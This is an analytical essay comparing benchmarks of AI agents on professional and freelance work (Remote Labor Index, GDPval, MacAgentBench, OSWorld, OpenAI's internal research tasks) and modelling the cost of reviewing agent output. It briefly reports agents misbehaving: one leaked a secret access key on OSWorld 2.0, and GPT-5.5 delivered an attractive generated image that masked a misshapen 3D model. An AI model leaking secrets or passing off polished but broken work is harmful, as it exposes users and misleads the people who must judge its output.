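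The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to the freelancers. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

The selection of projects raises agents' scores in some ways and lowers them in others. The developers excluded work that requires teamwork or conversation with the client, which agents might find hard. They also excluded content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. Freelancers chose which samples to offer, and most probably left out their worst work, so the standard may be higher than what a typical client gets.

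### How people judge the work

The agent receives the brief and the files, along with an instruction not to ask questions. An evaluator then compares its work with the freelancer's and picks one of three verdicts: a reasonable client would not accept it, it is as good as the freelancer's, or it is better. Three evaluators judge each project and the majority decides. The headline measure is

automation rate = projects rated as good or better / projects judged.

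Evaluators forgive small flaws in the agent's work if the freelancer's work has similar ones. But they know which version is the agent's, and their training covers common AI mistakes, so some may look harder for faults in that version.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. That sounds impressive, but almost everything failed. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of the work would agree about 95% of the time, because

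0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 0.95.

The developers' own checks are better evidence. The developers reviewed every verdict in an agent's favour, which makes it less likely that bad work passed. Two of them also judged a random sample of 50 projects and found no good work that evaluators had rejected, but with a sample that small, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 5.8%. If evaluators had wrongly failed even 5% of the rejected work, correcting those mistakes would have roughly tripled an automation rate of 2.5%.

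### From 2.5% to 15.8%

In October 2025 the best agent was Manus, which succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. Those projects were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%, so Manus mostly succeeded on cheap ones. Many failures were obvious. Some agents delivered files that would not open, and one video lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for three newer models. The table adds the number of projects each percentage implies.

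| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Fable 5's first published score was 16.1%, when evaluators had judged only 218 of its projects, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard also lists 15.8%. Neither it nor the Center for AI Safety's page has a score for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

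The leaderboard gives no confidence intervals, but the formula for pass-or-fail tasks gives a margin of ±4.6 points for Fable 5's score of 15.8%. Its lead over Opus 4.8 is 7.5 ± 5.8 points, which is too large for the choice of projects alone to explain. Opus 4.8's two-point lead over GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance.

Some of the rise since October 2025 comes from a better set-up. The early agents spent an average of $2.34 per project. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 used the same harness, so that doesn't explain the difference between them, but Fable 5's larger budget might explain part of it.

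Fable 5 isn't necessarily cheaper than a freelancer. If it had spent all $150 on every project, each acceptable result would have cost

$150 / 0.158 ≈ $950,

compared with an average of $633 for the freelancers. It actually spent less, because the Center for AI Safety set the budgets so that most projects would finish within them. But the client would also have to work out which sixth of the work was acceptable.

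Even the better-looking work often falls short. The Center for AI Safety shows three examples of Fable 5's work and says a client wouldn't accept any of them as finished. Fable 5's engagement ring was far better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude.

### An AI judge passes too much

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens the agent's work and the professional's in real software and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. The Center adjusted the judge to pass about 3% of the work by four earlier models, close to the 3.3% that human evaluators had passed, and then tried it on two newer models.

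| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge passed two to three times as much work as human judges did, but it still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

Such a judge can miss flaws like those in one of GPT-5.5's projects. The client wanted a redesigned bathroom, with a 3D model and realistic images of it. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive image, but it had used an image generator to make it, and the 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model and look at its geometry, which takes the same computer skills that agents lack when they do the work.

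Adjusting the judge on earlier models could not have prevented this, because the adjustment made it pass about the right number of projects, but not necessarily the right ones. If the judge relied on how polished the work looked, it would have seemed accurate until agents could produce polished images of bad designs.

### Blind comparison with experts

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations that people do mostly on computers, from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. Their former employers include Boeing, Goldman Sachs and Massachusetts General Hospital. Each task has a request, any reference files and a finished piece of work.

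OpenAI used 220 of the tasks to compare agents with the experts. The median task in this set takes a professional about five hours. Other experts in the same occupation ranked two or more unlabelled versions of the work, spending over an hour on each comparison. The grading was not perfectly blind, since OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first in the initial results, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. Arora (2025) reports in *GDPVAL* that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December 2025.

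The score counts ties as wins for the agent, so an agent as good as the experts would score above 50%. If 10% of comparisons were ties and each side won half of the rest, the agent would score 55%. Opus 4.1, which scored 47.6%, was therefore a little more than 2.4 points below parity. GPT-5.2 was above parity unless more than about 42% of its comparisons were ties.

A high win rate saves less work than it seems to, because someone has to check the result. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that a professional needs 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an agent's version. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and had a win rate of 39%. If the professional reviews GPT-5's version and redoes the task whenever it is not good enough, the average time is

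4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the professional, but using it this way made the whole job only 1.12 times as fast. With a win rate of 70.9% and the same review time, the average time per job would fall to about 231 minutes, or 1.75 times as fast. The calculation assumes that a reviewer always knows when to reject the agent's work, and it leaves out the consequences of serious mistakes that get through.

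These results all come from the original GDPval. OpenAI also has an internal GDPval v2, but the 2025 paper covers only the first version, so readers cannot use it to interpret a v2 score. GDPval-AA v2 is a separate test, created because paying experts to grade is expensive and slow, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. Scores on either v2 test do not continue the series from 47.6% to 70.9%.

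### Why one model can score 71% and 2.5%

Project length may not explain the gap between the two benchmarks' results. The median freelance project in the Remote Labor Index takes more than twice as long as the median GDPval task, and agents did worse on longer GDPval tasks. But on the Remote Labor Index, their success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Agents can finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. For this reason, the Center for AI Safety decided against calculating time horizons from these projects.

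The medium of the work probably matters more. Mazeika and colleagues say GDPval covers tasks common to many professions, such as writing, web search and administration. Their projects include much more video, 3D modelling, architecture and game design, where an agent has to watch, listen to or play its output to find mistakes. They attribute many failures to agents' inability to check and correct this kind of work. Agents' early successes included logos, sound effects, written reports and interactive charts.

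GDPval also shows that checking can help. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points after OpenAI changed its prompt, including by telling it to convert its documents and slides into images and look at them. An agent can check a slide from one image, but a building model or an animation takes much more inspection.

Agents can do better on other formats than on plain text. On GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons with professionals' work on plain text but 45% to 48% on spreadsheets, PDFs and slides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). The plain-text tasks tended to come from different occupations, so the format itself may not be the cause.

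Context probably explains less of the difference. GDPval's requests can specify where to find data and how to format the result, and GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut them to 42% of their original length. But the Remote Labor Index also supplies detailed briefs. The bathroom brief gives the number of views, the minimum image size and the file formats. Missing context may be a bigger problem in ordinary jobs, where a manager might just ask for "something for Thursday's meeting".

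The two benchmarks also set different thresholds. On the Remote Labor Index, an agent fails if a reasonable client would reject its work. On GDPval it can win with poor work if the expert's version is worse. In another way GDPval is stricter, because an agent can lose with work that is perfectly usable. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losses, they rated only about 29% of them as bad or catastrophic. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so if all its winning work was usable, the unusable share was

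0.29 × 0.61 ≈ 18%.

On that assumption, about 82% of GPT-5's work on GDPval was usable, but only 1.7% of its freelance projects were acceptable. Judging GDPval by usability would therefore widen the gap between the benchmarks.

Disagreement between graders also affects the results. GDPval's experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, which is what would happen if each picked the better version about 82% of the time and their mistakes were independent. An agent that was truly better in 30% of comparisons would then seem to win

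0.30 × 0.82 + 0.70 × 0.18 ≈ 37%.

Graders' random mistakes pull win rates towards 50%, which makes the gap between agents and experts look smaller, whichever is ahead. They can't explain how GPT-5.2 reached 71%. Disagreement between evaluators has had less effect on the Remote Labor Index so far, because most failures were obvious. Its developers expect evaluators to disagree more as agents improve.

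### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) also takes its tasks from professionals, with more than 250 industry experts helping to develop over 1,000 tasks in 55 fields. No judge compares the agent's work with theirs. In one legal task, for example, the agent calculates fees from a billing register under a jurisdiction's rules, and a script compares the total with a hidden reference answer.

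Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* page describes a success rate, which it calls the pass rate, and a partial score. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that in 2026 GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 24.0% and Claude Fable 5 had 22.0%. Fable 5's safeguards had sent some of the tasks to the weaker Opus 4.8. On the tasks that Fable 5 did itself, it passed 22.8% and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%, so the two were about level. On the hardest tier, the agents in the original paper had an average pass rate below 1%.

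In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported a partial score of 75.8% for one of its models, as recorded by LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam*. The score is from a version of the benchmark with 122 tasks and a five-hour limit. Partial scores can be much higher than pass rates, so this result doesn't mean that pass rates tripled. On OSWorld 2.0, an agent with a similar partial score finished only 28% of the tasks.

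These figures measure how far agents fall short of the benchmark's rubric, rather than the gap between agents and people. Professionals supplied the tasks, but a pass rate of 24% comes from checking the agent's work against a reference answer and a script, and an experienced lawyer might also lose marks under that script.

### What one employer would accept

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged the results by the standards they expect of employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on Epoch's rubric in October 2026. In February, an Epoch researcher had tried to hand over his own tasks to AI, and it failed all of them.

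The 65% is a partial score. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newer ones in the title, and none met the standard for an Epoch employee. Epoch is a small research organisation grading work it knows unusually well, so the result may not apply to other employers. But the test covers newer models than the published Remote Labor Index results do, and these newer models also fell short of professional work.

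## What does the gap say about readiness for unsupervised work?

An agent may be well worth using even if it falls short of the human baseline, but even one that beats the baseline may be unfit to work unsupervised. An average success rate doesn't show whether the agent will get the same job right every time, or what will happen when it fails. On a Mac benchmark published in July 2026, the best set-up solved 85% of tasks at least once in four tries but only 59% on all four.

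### The same task again

That benchmark, MacAgentBench, has 676 tasks in 25 Mac applications, according to Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents*. In one task, the agent reads a version number in the terminal and then sets a reminder. A script inspects the final state of the machine.

Claude Opus 4.6, running in the OpenClaw harness, solved 73.7% of tasks on its first try. Over four tries, the best set-up succeeded every time on 58.6% of tasks, sometimes on 26.6%, and never on 14.8%. Its failures cluster on particular tasks. If its chance of success had been 73.7% on every task, it would have passed all four tries on only about 30% of them and failed all four on almost none.

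This clustering helps employers with recurring jobs, because a few trial runs can show which jobs to keep away from the agent. But four successful trials don't prove much. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a job has a 66% chance of passing all four (0.9⁴), and if the job then runs every working day, the agent will fail about once a fortnight. To show with 95% confidence that the agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, the employer would need about 300 consecutive successes.

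Much of the Mac agent's performance came from recipes, the ready-made instructions that OpenClaw includes for common chores such as managing reminders from the command line. On tasks that matched a recipe, OpenClaw with Claude scored 89.4%, while a plain agent working from screenshots scored 55.9%. On tasks without a recipe, OpenClaw lost its advantage, and most models did worse in it than in the plain set-up. A company with an unusual workflow should expect less than the headline score, unless the job recurs often enough to justify writing a recipe for it.

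*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) found a wider spread on OSWorld. Simular's Agent S3, running on GPT-5, solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs and about 36% all ten times. The students tested on OSWorld scored 72%, so a developer could use the same ten runs to rank the agent above or below people, depending on which figure they reported.

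They found that randomness in how a model picks its words was not the main cause of the inconsistency. Removing this randomness made two small models more consistent and a third model less consistent, but all three still failed some tasks they had solved before. Cosmetic changes to the screen lowered the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs from 61.2% to 55.7%.

Unclear instructions mattered more. The researchers rewrote the instructions to state what the checker tested for. In a separate test, a simulated user explained what had gone wrong after each failure, and the agent could retry up to five times.

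| Model | Average success, one run | All three runs | All three, clearer instructions | All three, feedback and retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 57.6% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 67.3% | 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 38.2% | 63.4% |

Some apparent unreliability therefore comes from the agent interpreting a vague request differently on each run. For GPT-5, one run with clear instructions worked about as well as several retries after being told only that it had failed. Kimi gained most from feedback, but an agent that needs someone to explain its mistakes can't work unsupervised.

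The main benchmarks have no comparable figures for human consistency. The OSWorld and WebArena students apparently attempted each task only once, and τ-bench has no human score. Yin and colleagues had people repeat browser tasks, but right after the first attempt, so the second score reflects practice as well as consistency. The people who misread WebArena's instructions would presumably not misread them every time, so human consistency is surely below 100% too. MacAgentBench would be a good place to measure it, because it expands each of 169 original tasks into four variants. The same person could do one variant a week for a month.

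### Work that nobody can check quickly

Repeated runs help only if someone can tell which runs succeeded. In November 2026, METR included tasks where telling success from failure takes judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models were worse than people at scoring arguments. It also quotes METR as rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if a design can clear METR's bar without being one its staff would use. On that reading,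 models have improved a good deal at designing evaluations but still can't do it unsupervised.

The philosophical task may draw on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments that METR (2026) used in September as one of five pre-release tests of Opus 5.5. If the reference ratings come from people, a model loses marks whenever it disagrees with the raters, even if it has spotted a flaw they missed, so a small human lead would be hard to interpret.

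Slow checking also makes training harder, because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a program can judge success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to verify. So agents may be weakest at the work where an employer would find their mistakes hardest to catch. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish.

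### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Workplace records are less artificial than benchmarks because they cover tasks that somebody wanted done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents complete tasks for the company's own researchers without anyone stepping in.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

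The rates vary with the kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 79% for monitoring training runs, 69% for communication, 58% for analysis, 43% for building research infrastructure and 25% for writing the software that serves models to users.

OpenAI described its method in an earlier *Research acceleration* (2026) post, published in September. An AI agent classified researchers' sessions by whether the task succeeded. Difficulty was the estimated time a person would need, so these hours, unlike most of METR's, were not measured by timing people. OpenAI has since updated the method, so some details may differ for the November figures.

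The September analysis also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose that, of 100 tasks, 40 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear. The reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere between 40% and 60%. The uncertain cases may well include polished work with a hidden mistake, and OpenAI's researchers complain that assignments that look finished can need substantial correction.

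The same post reports that over the previous six months, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Counting only the tasks that agents finished alone would therefore have cut the success rate by more than half.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers also changed what they delegated. That can change the average success rate even if the agents stay the same. At the rates above, a team that delegates equal amounts of analysis and serving software would see a success rate of 41.5%. If it shifted to four-fifths analysis, the rate would rise to 51.4%. But OpenAI's researchers were handing over more high-level work during 2026, which could have pushed the rate down. The doubling in seven months probably reflects both better agents and better delegation, in unknown proportions.

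### Naam's case against the charts

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that these workplace figures discredit the usual charts of AI progress. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates of this 80% time horizon are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also argues that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the charts imply.

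The 33-fold figure compares OpenAI's data with a projection. METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the newest models, so Naam used a rule of thumb that converts a general capability score into a time horizon. The projected horizon is about 8.8 hours, compared with OpenAI's 16 minutes. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure. Nobody has measured a 33-fold ratio, though the true ratio is probably above 15 because the newer models are stronger.

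An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length, such as impossible requests, broken tools, and reviewers who reject work that would pass a test. The table uses a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours, whose odds of success fall by about 45% each time the task length doubles. It shows what happens if a fixed share of the agent's otherwise successful work fails for such reasons.

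| Share of successes lost | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 hours | 97 minutes |
| 10% | 6.2 hours | 43 minutes |
| 15% | 5.3 hours | 20 minutes |
| 18% | 4.8 hours | 7 minutes |

Losing 15% of successes shortens the 50% horizon by a third and the 80% horizon by four-fifths. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools, and says uncertainty about this adjustment hardly affects his conclusions. But an error of only a few points in the adjustment could change the 80% horizon by a factor of two or more.

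A stricter acceptance standard could have an even larger effect. According to an online summary, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected, for poor quality or broken conventions, half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests. If reviewers rejected half of an agent's passing work at every task length, its success rate could not exceed 50%, so it would have no 80% horizon even if it passed every test.

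The 50% point gives a steadier comparison. Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two October rates, with each range represented by its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. The best public model METR tested reached 27 hours, about 12 times as long.

Differences in how well people know the project could account for most or all of that. METR timed skilled newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on four issues from METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, a task it rates at two hours might take a newcomer 10 to 36 hours. Naam allows for a difference of up to tenfold and says his gaps are larger, which is true at 80% but only barely at 50%. The explanation fails if OpenAI's classifier estimated times for newcomers, which is possible because OpenAI describes the estimate only as the time "a human" would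 take.

Task selection could bias the comparison in either direction. METR needs tasks that a program can score, which favours well-defined work. Researchers choose what to delegate and may avoid jobs they expect an agent to fail, but they may also try very ambitious requests because a failed attempt takes little of their own time.

Naam's argument about growth is stronger. Fitting the same curve to the March rates gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes, so by this rough method the horizon doubled every five months between March and October. METR's benchmark horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which would widen the gap by a factor of about 1.5 over seven months. But doubling every five months is still fast. If that pace continued, agents at OpenAI would reach a 27-hour horizon on their workplace tasks in about 18 months.

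METR had already conceded part of Naam's point, saying that its tasks are cleaner than most economic work, and its November update tries to cover messier tasks. Cotra, writing in March, gave evidence in the opposite direction. Agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months, and the results were imperfect but better than expected from the agents' measured horizons. But those projects had unusually exact specifications, so an agent could keep testing its work against them.

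Naam is right that nobody should treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job an agent can do unsupervised. On the Remote Labor Index, even the best agent produced acceptable work on only about one in six freelance projects, which supports his point. But his stronger claim, that the charts are wrong about the growth of AI capabilities, doesn't follow from workplace data in which success rates doubled in seven months.

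### When a worse agent is worth using

OpenAI's researchers see agents fail every day but still use them heavily. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 of agent work per day at list prices, according to The Rundown AI. In a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. List prices overstate what the usage costs OpenAI, and a hypothetical trade is easy to make.

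At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises, and Claude itself produced some of the ratings behind the figure. Like OpenAI's spending, this is evidence that agents are useful to people who check their work, but it is little evidence about how agents perform unsupervised.

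The value of an agent depends on the cost of its work, the cost of checking it and the cost of the mistakes that get through. For a single task,

expected cost = work + review + (1 − *p*) × [*c* × redo + (1 − *c*) × *L*],

where *p* is the success rate, *c* is the share of failures that someone catches, and *L* is the cost of an error that nobody catches.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a task takes an employee two hours at $60 an hour, or $120. The employee succeeds 90% of the time and notices 95% of their failures, for instance because a total doesn't add up. When they notice one, someone else redoes the task correctly for another $120. An agent costs $5 per attempt and never detects its own failures. A 15-minute review costs $15, catches 80% of the agent's failures and never rejects good work.

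With an agent that succeeds 70% of the time and a $200 cost for each undetected error, the expected cost with review is

5 + 15 + 0.30 × (0.80 × 120 + 0.20 × 200) ≈ $61.

The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Who does the task | Undetected error costs $200 | Undetected error costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee, 90% success | $132 | $181 |
| Agent, 70% success, no review | $65 | $3,005 |
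| Agent, 70% success, with review | $61 | $649 |
| Agent, 97% success, no review | $11 | $305 |
| Agent, 97% success, with review | $24 | $83 |

When errors are cheap, the weaker agent costs about half as much as the employee, even though its success rate is 20 points lower, and reviewing its work saves little money. When an error costs $10,000, even the agent that beats the employee by seven points costs more than the employee if it works alone, because it leaves an undetected error in 3% of tasks, compared with 0.5% for the employee. The two cost the same when an error costs about $5,000.

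With review, that result reverses, and the stronger agent becomes the cheapest option at $83. Fifteen minutes may not be enough for the review, though. On GDPval, professionals took about 27% as long to review an agent's version of a task as to do the task themselves, which here would be 32 minutes. The agent with review would then cost about $100, still much less than the employee. A bigger risk is that a reviewer who finds only three bad results in every hundred stops looking carefully. If the review caught none of the failures, the company would pay for it and still face the full $300 expected cost of errors.

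Benchmarks mostly measure *p*. They rarely report how many of its failures an agent flags or how long a person needs to find the rest. An ordinary task score may also leave out the most damaging failures, such as when an agent uploaded a secret access key on OSWorld 2.0.

Errors can also spread before anyone finds them. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal versions that a computer can check. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error that undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. A faulty manuscript is fairly easy to withdraw, but an agent that makes a similar mistake in a payments system may have sent the money by the time anyone notices.

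An employer can choose to review only some of an agent's work. In one case that Anthropic describes, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. A mistake before deployment would mostly have wasted the agent's time, so the engineer didn't need to review the work until it was about to affect other people.
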